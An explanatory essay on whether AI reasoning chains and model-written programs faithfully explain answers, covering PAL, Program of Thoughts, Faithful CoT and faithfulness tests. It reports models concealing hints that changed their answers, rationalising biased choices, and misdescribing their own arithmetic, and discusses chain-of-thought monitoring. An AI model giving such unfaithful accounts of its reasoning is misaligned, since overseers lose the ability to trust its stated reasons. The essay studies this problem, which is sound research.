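# Does running a model-written program explain the model's answer?

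## Language models, written reasoning and what makes an explanation faithful

A language model is software that predicts text. Since 2022, several research groups have built systems in which a model writes a small computer program for a question, separate software runs it, and the program's output becomes the answer. Some of these groups hold that the program explains the answer simply because the system works this way. Judging that claim requires knowing how a model answers without a program and why the reasoning it writes out is a doubtful guide to what it did.

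### How a model answers a question

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It may always pick the most probable token, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. This loop repeats until the answer is complete. It has no separate stages for working out the answer and reporting it.

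The prompt is the text a user supplies. In prompting with worked examples, the user puts a few solved questions before the new one, and the model continues the pattern without retraining. If the examples contain only questions and answers, the model tends to give only an answer. If each example also includes reasoning before the answer, the model writes reasoning first. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought.

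Writing out reasoning can make a model much more accurate. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) tested Codex, a model that OpenAI withdrew in March 2023, on a collection of grade-school maths problems called GSM8K. Codex got 19.6% right when the examples in its prompt gave only answers, and 63.3% when they included reasoning. Many models now write a chain of thought without any examples. An instruction to think step by step can be enough, and developers train reasoning models to write long chains before they answer.

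*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical chain of thought. The question asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the perimeter is the sum of the sides and that one side is missing, finds that side using Pythagoras' theorem (25 + 144 = 169, so 13 cm), and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. The text looks much like a good pupil's working, and a reader could easily take it as a record of how the model got to 30.

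### Faithful, plausible and correct

Whether a model's written reasoning records how it produced its answer is a question about faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties of explanations that earlier work had often conflated. A faithful explanation accurately represents the process that produced the model's answer. A plausible explanation convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. Correctness depends only on the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg excluded correctness from the test for faithfulness because one should be able to explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

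Each of these properties can occur without the others. Suppose a classifier of film reviews has learned to label every review that contains a semicolon as negative. It labels a glowing review negative, and the attached explanation reads "contains a semicolon". The explanation is faithful, even though the label is wrong and few readers would accept punctuation as a reason.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a kind of system in which an extra component, trained on justifications that people wrote, writes a justification for each decision. Nothing makes that text reflect how the system reached the decision, so the component can write a sensible justification for a wrong decision.

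In a variant of the triangle problem that Barez and colleagues use to illustrate a known fault, only the final answer is right. The model calculates the long side as 16, then adds 13 instead in a later line without comment, and so gets the correct perimeter. The working will not convince anyone who checks it, and it does not show where the 13 came from.

Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case. Their example was a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation gives the model's real grounds. Reading more carefully would not help the judge, because anyone who could tell whether the explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need an explanation. For the same reason, human ratings of explanations measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also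 distrusted all-or-nothing verdicts, because an explanation simplifies the model and will eventually fail to match its behavior on some input. They wanted a measure of degree, so that one could call an explanation faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

According to Barez and colleagues, written reasoning is faithful only if its steps causally affect the answer, the answer depends on those steps and not on some unstated factor, and the text includes every cause that matters. The text need not list every internal computation.

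### Why a chain of thought carries no guarantee

A language model produces a chain of thought and the answer after it in the same generation loop. Lyu and colleagues describe the two as one continuous string, with no dependency or constraint between them. If Q is the question, C the reasoning and A the answer, the model produces C with probability p(C | Q), and then A with probability p(A | Q, C). The reasoning can influence the answer because the model predicts A from text that includes C. But that text also includes Q, and the model may have learned to predict the answer from the question alone. In that case p(A | Q, C) equals p(A | Q), and even reasoning that looks good has no effect on the answer.

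*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), a study of synthetic tasks, calls this pattern skip-step reasoning. It also concludes that agreement between a model's chain and its answer is not enough to tell whether the chain is real step-by-step reasoning or an explanation after the fact.

Sometimes a model's answer visibly doesn't follow from its written reasoning. Lyu and colleagues open their paper with a chain of thought that a model wrote for a GSM8K problem. The final answer is 0, but the number 0 appears nowhere in the reasoning, so the chain leaves out whatever led the model to that answer. In another of their examples, the model correctly writes that a hummingbird weighs much more than a pea, then contradicts this reasoning by answering "yes". In an example about a household robot, the reasoning mentions only visits to the table and the counter, but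 the plan that follows also includes picking things up and putting them down.

Anyone can see when a model's answer doesn't follow from its written reasoning. Lyu and colleagues add that reasoning without a visible break isn't necessarily faithful, since nobody knows how the model actually predicted the answer. In practice, a user who corrects a bad step and has the model answer again may get another wrong answer, because the corrected step may not affect it.

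### Biased prompts and edited reasoning in 2023

Two experiments in 2023 looked for hidden mismatches between a model's written reasoning and how it reached its answer. In one, summarised by Barez and colleagues, Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, but their reasoning never mentioned the ordering. When that option was wrong, they wrote detailed reasoning to support it, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

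In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited a model's reasoning and left the question unchanged. They gave eight multiple-choice tests to a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and cut its written reasoning short after each sentence to see what it would answer at that point. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three tests of school science, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

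Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model originally chose the correct answer, 7.2%. When the 24% in its reasoning was changed to 20%, it continued from there to 6% and chose the option 4.67%, so the reasoning affected the answer on at least that problem. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not raise accuracy above the level without reasoning, which is evidence against the idea that the benefit came from extra computing time. Accuracy also barely changed when another model reworded the reasoning, which is evidence against a code hidden in the phrasing.

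On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion, which suggests that the larger model relied less on its written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suspected that a more capable model can often predict the answer without the chain. However, they could not independently observe the process inside the network, and they offered each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof that a chain was faithful.

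### What tests of newer models found in 2025 and 2026

Those models are long retired, and developers now train models specifically to reason in writing. In 2025 Anthropic published a test of two such models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. According to Barez and colleagues, the researchers put an answer in the prompt as a hint. The models usually gave that answer, even where they would often have chosen a different one without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

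The exact figures deserve little weight, because they vary with the model tested and with what counts as an acknowledgement. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tried Anthropic's six types of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs in all. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The lowest of these rates is about the same as the higher of Anthropic's two figures. Young also applied three automatic methods of identifying acknowledgements to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

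How often a model mentions a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested seven kinds on DeepSeek-R1. When a hint changed the model's answer, the model mentioned it 59% of the time for one kind, the highest rate, and never for another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained for reasoning, mentioned the first kind 7% of the time. Training for reasoning therefore seems to help, but the model's explanations still often omit hints that changed its answer.

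Hint tests can err in either direction. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's caution that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and add that a chain which mentions the hint may still omit other causes. Evidence from inside the network is harder to dispute, but it comes one case at a time. Barez and colleagues describe work in which Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation used something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying.

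A benchmark from late 2025 turned from averages to single chains. For Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, two experts labelled more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on questions of logic, mathematics, general fact and biology. Counting the chains by label and by whether the answer was right gives this:

| | Reasoning judged faithful | Reasoning judged unfaithful |
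|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The experts judged the reasoning unfaithful for nearly a quarter of the correct answers and faithful for almost half of the wrong ones. More accurate models did not always give more faithful explanations. On AQuA, Qwen2.5-7B got 88.6% of answers right and LLaMA3.1-8B got 75.3%, but 26% of Qwen's reasoning chains were unfaithful, compared with 22% of LLaMA's.

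The labels are human judgements, which Jacovi and Goldberg would consider a weakness. The experts relied on visible signs, such as skipped steps or reasoning that seemed to start from the answer, so they would have missed a smooth chain that had no bearing on the answer. The counts are good evidence that correctness and apparent faithfulness do not always coincide, but weaker evidence about what happened inside the models, all four of which were small or inexpensive.

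Written reasoning can still be useful. Barez and colleagues set out the case, made by some researchers, that a model cannot solve hard problems without the intermediate text, so the text is part of the computation. The 2023 algebra results fit that view. Other researchers value a chain of thought for monitoring, since even an incomplete one may reveal a bad intention. Barez and colleagues accept much of this but object to relying on chains that nobody has checked. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on the technique relied on unchecked chains, including 14 of the 35 on medicine.

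Lyu and colleagues proposed that the model write its reasoning partly as a program, and that a solver (ordinary deterministic software outside the model) run the program to get the answer. The model then has no chance to put down a 0 that its reasoning never mentions. Lanham and colleagues counted this among the methods more likely to be faithful by construction, that is, because of how the system works and without a test of each case. They also warned that the model might still reason after the fact. Jacovi and Goldberg had made the more general point in 2020 that built-in interpretability is only a claim until somebody verifies it.

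## How models answer by writing a program and running it

Three research groups arrived at almost the same design within a few months. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) introduced program-aided language models in November, and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) described a very similar method shortly afterwards. Lyu and colleagues followed in January 2023 with Faithful Chain-of-Thought (Faithful CoT).

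All three methods separate setup, in which the model turns the question into a program, from execution, in which a solver runs the program. Lyu and colleagues call setup "translation". The solver is usually a Python interpreter, the standard software that runs Python code.

### PAL: worked examples without the answers

Gao and colleagues noticed that models often break a problem into the right steps but then make an arithmetic mistake. Their method, PAL, therefore has the model work out the steps and uses Python to do the arithmetic.

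In an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, the reasoning in each worked example ends with a line such as "The answer is 11". Gao and colleagues rewrote the reasoning as a program and deleted that line, because they wanted the Python interpreter to produce the answer. Examples that ended in an answer would lead the model to predict one itself after the program. Without the answers, the model stops after writing the program, and the system runs the program to get the answer.

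In the notation used earlier, the model still produces the reasoning C from the question Q, but Python turns C into the answer A.

When earlier researchers had published a chain-of-thought prompt for a task, Gao and colleagues converted its examples into programs. This made the comparison fairer, since neither method had better examples. The prompt for maths problems has eight examples. Some of PAL's other prompts also include comments, which are notes in ordinary language that follow a # sign and that Python ignores. The maths examples have none, because comments brought no further benefit there. Readers can tell what each number stands for from names such as `bagel_cost`.

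The model writes the whole program before Python runs any of it. Gao and colleagues noted that Python could also run the program in pieces, with each result shown to the model along the way, but they chose a single run at the end for simplicity.

### The bagel problem, line by line

One of PAL's eight maths examples is about a woman called Olivia, who has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. How much money does she have left? A person wrote the program for this example, and the model's task is to write similar ones for new questions. Python goes through it from top to bottom:

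| Line of the program | What happens when Python runs it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `money_initial = 23` | Python stores Olivia's starting money under this name | 23 |
| `bagels = 5` | It stores the number of bagels | 5 |
| `bagel_cost = 3` | It stores the price of one bagel | 3 |
| `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` | It looks up 5 and 3 and multiplies them | 15 |
| `money_left = money_initial - money_spent` | It looks up 23 and 15 and subtracts | 8 |
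| `answer = money_left` | It copies the result to the name that holds the final answer | 8 |

The numbers 15 and 8 do not appear in the program; Python computes them when it runs the code. In a chain of thought, the model would write "15" and "8" itself, predicting each one as it would any other token.

Whoever writes the program still has to pick out the three numbers that matter and decide to multiply two of them and subtract the product from the third. Python doesn't check those decisions. If the fifth line had a plus sign instead of a minus sign, Python would return 38 without raising an error.

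The problem that Gao and colleagues use to introduce PAL illustrates this limit, perhaps unintentionally. A bakery bakes 200 loaves and sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and a shop returns 6. In the chain of thought they print, the model calculates 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. It should have added the returned loaves, which gives 74. The arithmetic is correct, though, so Python would also have returned 62 for the model's expression.

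Another example from the PAL paper shows the benefit of the interpreter more clearly. Jane was born on the last day of February 2001, today is her sixteenth birthday, and the task is to give the date 24 hours later. In its chain of thought, the model correctly writes that the last day of February is the 28th, but it then answers 29 February 2017, which does not exist. The PAL program adds 24 hours using a Python calendar library and gets 1 March.

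### Program of Thoughts: loops and equations

Chen and colleagues argued for moving calculation out of the model because models make arithmetic mistakes, cannot reliably solve complicated equations, and are bad at repeating a step many times. They calculated that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of getting 50 in a row right. A Python program can express the same 50 steps as a loop of a few lines.

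For equations, Program of Thoughts uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra. One example in its prompt concerns a 600 km flight. Bad weather cuts the average speed by 200 km/h and adds half an hour, and the question asks for the duration of the flight. The program gives the unknown duration a name, here d, and writes the original speed as 600/d and the reduced speed as 600/(d + 0.5). It then tells SymPy that the difference between them is 200:

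600/d − 600/(d + 0.5) = 200

SymPy returns d = 1 hour, which is right, since the speeds are then 600 and 400 km/h. The solver does more here than in the bagel problem, because the program describes how the quantities are related and SymPy finds the value that fits.

Chen and colleagues usually gave the model four to eight worked examples, but they also tried giving it only an instruction to write a program. Without examples, the model sometimes wrote its reasoning in comments and neglected the code. They discouraged this by making the # sign, which begins a Python comment, slightly less probable. They also restricted the programs to a fixed set of Python modules, because a program might otherwise do something harmful, such as deleting a folder.

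The flight problem comes from AQuA, the set of multiple-choice algebra questions. AQuA is an exception to the usual design because the interpreter returns a number, but the answer must be one of five options. Chen and colleagues gave the number back to the model and had it choose the closest option. Lyu and colleagues did the same, so in both systems the model makes the final choice on AQuA.

### Faithful CoT: comments, code and several kinds of solver

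Lyu and colleagues say that their goal was interpretability, whereas the goal of PAL and Program of Thoughts was performance. The other two papers support this description. In PAL, Gao and colleagues call the interpreter's work "correct by construction, given the right program", which is a claim about accuracy. Lyu and colleagues claim that their method guarantees a faithful explanation of the answer.

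The difference in motive affects what the model writes. In Program of Thoughts, and in PAL for maths problems, it writes mostly bare code, whereas in Faithful CoT it mixes code with structured comments, partly so that people who cannot program can follow the reasoning. In the maths prompt, each comment has a smaller question, a note of whether it depends on earlier answers, and either the supporting words from the problem or a fact from outside it, such as the number of days in a week. A line of code then answers the question.

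In one worked example, a grove has 15 trees, workers plant some more, and afterwards there are 21. The comments contain questions about how many trees there were at the beginning, how many there were at the end and how many the workers planted. The last answer depends on the other two, so its code subtracts the first number from the second. Python ignores all the comments and runs the code, which returns 6.

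Lyu and colleagues also went beyond arithmetic, which required other languages and solvers. For StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps, they used Datalog, a language whose programs consist of facts and rules. One example asks whether a pear would sink in water. In the program's comments, the model asks for the density of each and answers that a pear has about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre and water has 1. The program restates both answers as Datalog facts and adds a rule that the answer is yes only if the pear is denser. The Datalog interpreter applies the rule and finds that the pear would not sink. The question doesn't give the densities, so the model has to supply them from what it learned in training, and the solver only compares them. For two other sets of multi-step questions, one about dates and one about sport, the programs are in Python.

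The robot tasks come from SayCan, a dataset of requests to a kitchen robot. When a user asks the robot to bring something to eat that isn't sweet, the program describes a desired state of the kitchen: there is a snack, it is not sweet, and it is where the user is. The program is in PDDL, a language for defining planning problems. A planner then searches for a sequence of permitted actions that leads to that state. These actions include finding an object, picking it up and putting it down.

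Questions about family relations come from a dataset called CLUTRR. In one story, Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to the hospital, and Dorothy's son Vincent arrives afterwards. The question is how Vincent is related to Gabrielle. The model writes that Vincent is Dorothy's son and that Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter. The solver has a fixed list of rules for combining relations, including the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson, so the solver returns "grandson".

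### Accuracy in 2022 and 2023

All three groups ran their main tests on the same version of OpenAI's Codex. The table compares each method's score with the score the same group measured for a chain of thought from that model. Scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly in one attempt.

| Method | Dataset | Chain of thought | Program and solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | GSM8K (school maths) | 65.6 | 72.0 |
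| PAL | GSM-hard (the same with large numbers) | 23.1 | 61.2 |
| Program of Thoughts | GSM8K | 63.1 | 71.6 |
| Program of Thoughts | FinQA (company finance) | 40.4 | 64.5 |
| Faithful CoT | GSM8K | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| Faithful CoT | Date questions | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Faithful CoT | SayCan (robot planning) | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| Faithful CoT | CLUTRR (family relations) | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Faithful CoT | StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 72.5 | 63.0 |

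PAL beat chain of thought on all 13 tasks that Gao and colleagues tried, and Program of Thoughts beat it on all seven datasets in its main comparison. Faithful CoT beat it on nine of ten, but by only 0.2 points on ASDiv, a set of maths problems, and 0.5 points on the questions about sport.

The advantage on GSM8K shrank when the researchers had the model answer each question 40 times and took the most frequent answer. With Codex, chain of thought then reached 78.0%, compared with 80.4% for PAL and 80.0% for each of the other two methods. On CLUTRR, however, this voting widened Faithful CoT's lead to 26 points.

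Chen and colleagues also tested a version of chain of thought in which software recalculated the equations in the model's text. This raised Codex's accuracy on GSM8K from 63.1% to 65.4%, still about six points below Program of Thoughts. They attributed the small gain to the rigid way the software had to find and correct equations after the model had finished writing. In a program, by contrast, each result automatically feeds into the later lines that use it.

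The biggest gap in the table is on GSM-hard. Half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so Gao and colleagues made this harder version by replacing one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits. They compared 25 of the model's chains of thought on the two versions and found nearly identical reasoning in 16 cases. This is good evidence for their conclusion that the model was mainly failing at arithmetic and was not confused by the large numbers.

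However, the dataset favours PAL. Gao and colleagues needed new correct answers for more than 1,300 altered questions, and they got most of them by taking PAL programs that had answered the original question correctly and running them with the new number. They worked out only the last 50 by hand. They also checked 25 of the programs by hand and found no mistakes, but acknowledged that a program can be wrong even if it answers the original question correctly.

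The altered questions can also be absurd. In one, a bumper-car rink has 9,318,738 red cars but only 75 cars in total, so a correct calculation gives minus 46,593,607 yellow cars. *MARIO* (2024) criticises the dataset for such questions and presents a later system that checks whether a program's result makes sense. Methods like PAL return whatever number the code produces, which is marked correct, while a system that rejects a negative number of cars is marked wrong. The criticism also offers an explanation for the *MARIO* system's own lower score on GSM-hard, but the bumper-car question suggests that it is partly justified.

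Program of Thoughts did especially well on FinQA, where the questions often involve amounts in the millions. Chen and colleagues attribute its lead over chain of thought mainly to the model's miscalculations with large numbers. Small rounding errors don't explain the gap, because a chain-of-thought answer on this dataset counted as correct if it was within 0.1% of the right one.

### Where programs did worse, and what errors remained

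On StrategyQA, Faithful CoT scored 63.0%, slightly below even a prompt whose examples gave only answers (63.9%). Lyu and colleagues examined 70 questions that chain of thought got right and Faithful CoT got wrong. In 29% of them, the program wasn't valid Datalog, and they suspected that Codex had seen little Datalog in training. In another 24%, the model kept generating subquestions without end. For a question about whether potatoes are native to Europe, it correctly placed them in the Andes, then generated a subquestion about which continent the Andes were in, and continued through the Solar System and the Multiverse to something called the Quindecaverse. Many StrategyQA questions are also hard because of the facts they require rather than the reasoning, and a solver can't supply missing facts.

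A stronger model did not fix this. In a post on DebugML, Lyu and colleagues report that Faithful CoT with GPT-4 scored only 54.0% on StrategyQA, which is close to chance because the questions are yes-or-no. On family relations, its score fell from 58.9% with Codex to 12.1% with ChatGPT. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that with text-davinci-001, an older OpenAI model that was poor at writing code, PAL scored 8.6% on GSM8K while chain of thought scored 26.5%. Using a solver for the calculation helps only if the model can write a program that the solver can use.

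Even when the program runs, the model may have set the problem up wrongly. Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong on numerical questions about financial reports. In 47% the program used a wrong value, in 33% it had the wrong logic, and in 15% it had both faults. They thought the remaining 5% were correct. Lyu and colleagues classified 100 of their system's errors on GSM8K. The most common error, at 49%, was a wrong subquestion in the program's comments.

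One of those 100 errors concerns a man called Martin, who will lose 1.25 pounds a week if he has Cheerios for breakfast and gain 1.75 pounds a week if he has doughnuts. The question is how far apart the two outcomes will be after five weeks. The program multiplies both figures by five and subtracts one from the other, which gives 2.5 pounds. Python ran the program correctly, but the program should have added the loss and the gain to get 15 pounds.

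Setup also explains why all three methods have the model write its program in small steps. When Gao and colleagues used examples that put each calculation on a single line, PAL's score on GSM8K dropped from 72.0% to 47.8%. Chen and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 71.6% to 45.8%, when they had the model write one equation for the whole problem. Python can evaluate a long expression as easily as several short ones, so the steps must have helped the model write a correct program.

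### How the comparison has aged

Within months, GPT-4 had raised the scores of both approaches. With GPT-4 on GSM8K, Chen and colleagues reported 97.2% for Program of Thoughts and 92.0% for chain of thought. Lyu and colleagues reported 95.0% for Faithful CoT but only 64.9% for chain of thought. The two chain-of-thought scores are 27 points apart, although both groups nominally used the same model and technique on the same test. The Codex baselines are much closer to each other, at 63.1%, 63.3% and 65.6%, so the Codex comparisons are more reliable.

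GSM8K is now little help in judging which method is better. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters gets 91.1% of a sample of its questions right with a chain of thought and 23.1% without one. But small models still make more mistakes in longer calculations. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) compares versions of Qwen3-8B trained on the same 1,353 GSM8K questions, with solutions in ordinary language, in Python, or in Lean, a language for formal proofs. The version trained on ordinary language got 69% of test problems right when they had two operations, but only 11% when they had six. The versions that wrote programs for a computer to run stayed at 86% or above throughout. Python and Lean did about equally well, so running the program seems to matter more than which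 of these two languages it is in.

### What happens without the interpreter

Gao and colleagues tested whether writing a program improves a model's answers simply because code is a good way to organise a problem. They removed the interpreter and added the final answer to the end of each example program, so that Codex would write a program and then predict its result. For instance, an example about a boy who starts with five toys and receives two from each parent now ended with `ans = 9`. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, only 3.5 points higher than when Codex answered without any reasoning.

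Lyu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Faithful CoT and reported that accuracy fell by 50.8 points on GSM8K, 22.9 on the date questions and 19.4 on family relations, but rose by 2.9 on SayCan. The scores in their appendix imply slightly different changes for the last three, with falls of 23.7 on dates and 18.0 on family relations and a rise of 1.0 on SayCan. SayCan has only 103 test requests, so even a 2.9-point rise means three more correct plans.

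SayCan probably differs because it leaves the solver very little to work out. Lyu and colleagues point out that the robot has only three kinds of action, and that each action in the plan corresponds directly to part of what the model has already written. A maths answer, by contrast, is a single number that depends on every line of the program.

On the other three datasets, then, the interpreter or other solver made a real contribution to the answers. The GSM8K results are also evidence against the suspicion that Codex usually had the answer already and wrote a program to match. If so, it could have written the same answer after the program without an interpreter, but on roughly half of the questions it could not.

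But these tests don't show that the program represents the model's reasoning, because they change what happens after the model writes the program and don't show how it came to write it. Suppose a model writes the bagel program for itself. It may have multiplied 5 by 3 because it had worked out that each bagel costs $3, or because the word "each" often goes with multiplication in problems like this. Either way, the program would be the same, Python would return 8, and removing Python could hurt the model's performance just as much.

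The tests also put the model at some disadvantage. Codex scored 65.6% with a chain of thought and 23.2% when it wrote a program and had to work out the output without an interpreter, even though both methods involve writing out steps. This is probably because a program, unlike a chain of thought, doesn't include the intermediate results. After writing the bagel program, a model without an interpreter has to give the answer, 8, without first writing the intermediate result, 15.

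*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) tested the effects of planning and execution separately. Models wrote a plan for solving a problem and then either answered at once, worked through the plan in writing, or left it to a solver. For many datasets and models, having a plan did not account for most of the improvement over answering directly without a plan. Strong results required working through the plan in writing or using a solver, and the solver did best in most settings.

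Gao and colleagues concluded that language models could write a plan but were "still incapable of executing" it. This was a fair description of Codex in their test, but it is out of date as a general claim. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) describes newer models as impressive at predicting what a program will return, and sorts their remaining mistakes into nine categories. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) reports that models trained on step-by-step descriptions of real program runs could then simulate programs, including ones they had written. Removing the interpreter might reduce the accuracy of models like these much less than it reduced Codex's.

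## The argument that a program which computes the answer must explain it

Even if a newer model could predict a program's result without an interpreter, that would not weaken the case for calling the program a faithful explanation. The case depends on how the system actually produced the answer, and in PAL, Program of Thoughts and Faithful CoT a solver normally produced it by running the program. Lyu and colleagues give the argument in a single sentence: the chain is sure to be a faithful explanation because the answer results from deterministically executing its code. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

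1. The reported answer is the value that the program returned.
2. Deterministic software, separate from the model, ran the program.
3. So the question and the model affected the answer only through the program.
4. To state what determined an answer is to explain it faithfully.
5. So the program is a faithful explanation of the answer.

Steps 1 and 2 describe how the system is built, hence the phrase "by construction". They aren't true of every system that uses code. In some systems the model reads the result and then writes its own answer, and in others it runs part of the program itself. But both steps hold for PAL on a school maths problem, so the rest of the argument can be judged on that case.

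### What follows from running the program

Step 3 is a claim about causes. If someone saves the program for Olivia's bagels, deletes the question and never uses the model again, Python will still return 8 when it runs the program. It will also return 8 if someone attaches the program to a question about tennis balls. The question and the model affect the answer only through the program the model wrote. In a chain of thought, they can also affect the answer directly, because the model predicts the answer from text that still includes the question.

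A formula makes the difference easier to see. Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, treated a chain of thought as an extra variable between question and answer. To find the probability of an answer, one considers every text the model might write first. One multiplies the probability of each text by the probability of the answer given that text and the question, and then adds up the products. In the notation used earlier, with a for a particular answer:

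P(a | Q) = Σ_C P(C | Q) × P(a | Q, C)

If C is a program and steps 1 and 2 hold, the last term gets much simpler. Python returns one value for each program, so the probability of getting a from it is either 1 or 0:

P(a | Q) = Σ_C P(C | Q) × [run(C) = a]

Here run(C) is the value that the solver returns for program C. The square bracket equals 1 if that value is a, and 0 if it isn't. Q no longer appears in the last term, which is step 3 in symbols. (A program that asks for a random number can return different values on different runs. The bracket would then have to be a probability again, but Q would still be missing from it.)

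Some invented numbers show what the formula leaves open. Suppose a model answers Olivia's question by writing the bagel program with probability 0.80, the same program with a plus sign instead of the minus sign with probability 0.15, and a program containing only the line `answer = 8` with probability 0.05. When run in Python, the three programs return 8, 38 and 8 respectively, so the probability of the answer 8 is 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.85.

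Anyone can check the ones and zeros by running the programs in Python. The other three numbers come from the model, and steps 1 to 3 place no limits on them. Those steps would still be true if the model wrote `answer = 8` with probability 0.80 and the full bagel program with probability 0.05, whatever made it prefer one program to another. So they establish how a program leads to an answer (the bracket), but not how a question leads to a program (P(C | Q)).

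Removing the randomness makes the answer repeatable but doesn't explain why the model writes a particular program. In their main tests, Lyu and colleagues had the model always pick the most probable token, so that it would write the same program every time. That program then has a probability of 1, and the sum has a single term.

### Two programs that return 8

Olivia's question is a good test of step 4, which connects causes to explanations. Suppose one program computes 23 − 5 × 3 and another is the single line `answer = 8`. Steps 1 to 3 are true of both, so if step 4 is right, both are faithful explanations. But someone who wants to know why Olivia has $8 left learns from the full program that she spent five times $3 out of $23, and learns nothing new from the single line.

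A defender of step 4 can reply that the single line is a faithful but uninformative explanation, since Python only stored a constant and the code represents this accurately. The reply is consistent, but it makes the guarantee very easy to meet. Any chatbot could write `answer = 8` where it would have written 8 and pass the line to Python. It would reach its answers exactly as before, yet every answer would come with an explanation that is faithful by construction.

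The bagel program is therefore informative because the model left the multiplication and subtraction to Python, rather than because of the guarantee. Nothing in the five steps requires a model to leave the arithmetic to Python. Only experiments can show how often models write an answer into the program in advance.

Many programs carry out only part of the reasoning behind an answer. One question in PAL's prompts lists vegetables along with furniture and fridges, and asks how many vegetables there are. The program Gao and colleagues wrote for it lists the five kinds of vegetable with their numbers, and Python adds them up to get 7. Deciding what counts as a vegetable is arguably the harder part of the question, and it happens before Python runs. A reader can see which things the program counts, but not why they were chosen.

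### Predicting the next answer

A stricter standard separates the two programs for Olivia's question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In their experiments the observer was a second language model. It saw a question, the first model's answer and a slightly altered question, and it predicted the first model's answer to the altered one. It did this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is the improvement in accuracy as a share of the improvement that was possible:

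score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the score is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. Explanations that allow perfect prediction score 1, useless ones score 0, and misleading ones score less than 0.

Suppose Olivia buys six bagels in the altered question. An observer with the full program can replace the 5 with a 6 and predict 23 − 18 = 5. The line `answer = 8` doesn't help the observer predict the new answer, because the observer already had the 8. Step 4 is false by this standard, because the line states exactly what determined the answer but doesn't explain it.

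However, the full program isn't guaranteed to pass either. When the system gets the six-bagel question, the model writes a new program instead of rerunning the old one with a 6 in it, and the new program may be quite different. The observer's prediction is therefore only as reliable as the model is consistent from one question to the next, and running the first program doesn't ensure that consistency.

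Mayne and colleagues found the same kind of inconsistency in explanations written in ordinary language. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers were equal it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Across 18 models, explanations improved observer models' predictions by 11% to 37% of the maximum possible, but 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observer models to the wrong prediction.

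These tests covered two-way choices about health, business and ethics, with no programs involved, so the percentages don't carry over to PAL or Faithful CoT. The dilemma still illustrates how an explanation can contain a general rule that fits the answer perfectly, yet the model may not follow that rule the next time. A program is such a rule, even though the solver always applies it to the current question.

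### An earlier dispute over "by construction"

Researchers argued about this kind of guarantee before models wrote programs for solvers. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) concerns text classifiers with two stages. A selector picks some words from a text, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers counted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor received no other input. The selected words play the same role in this argument as the code does in the argument about programs.

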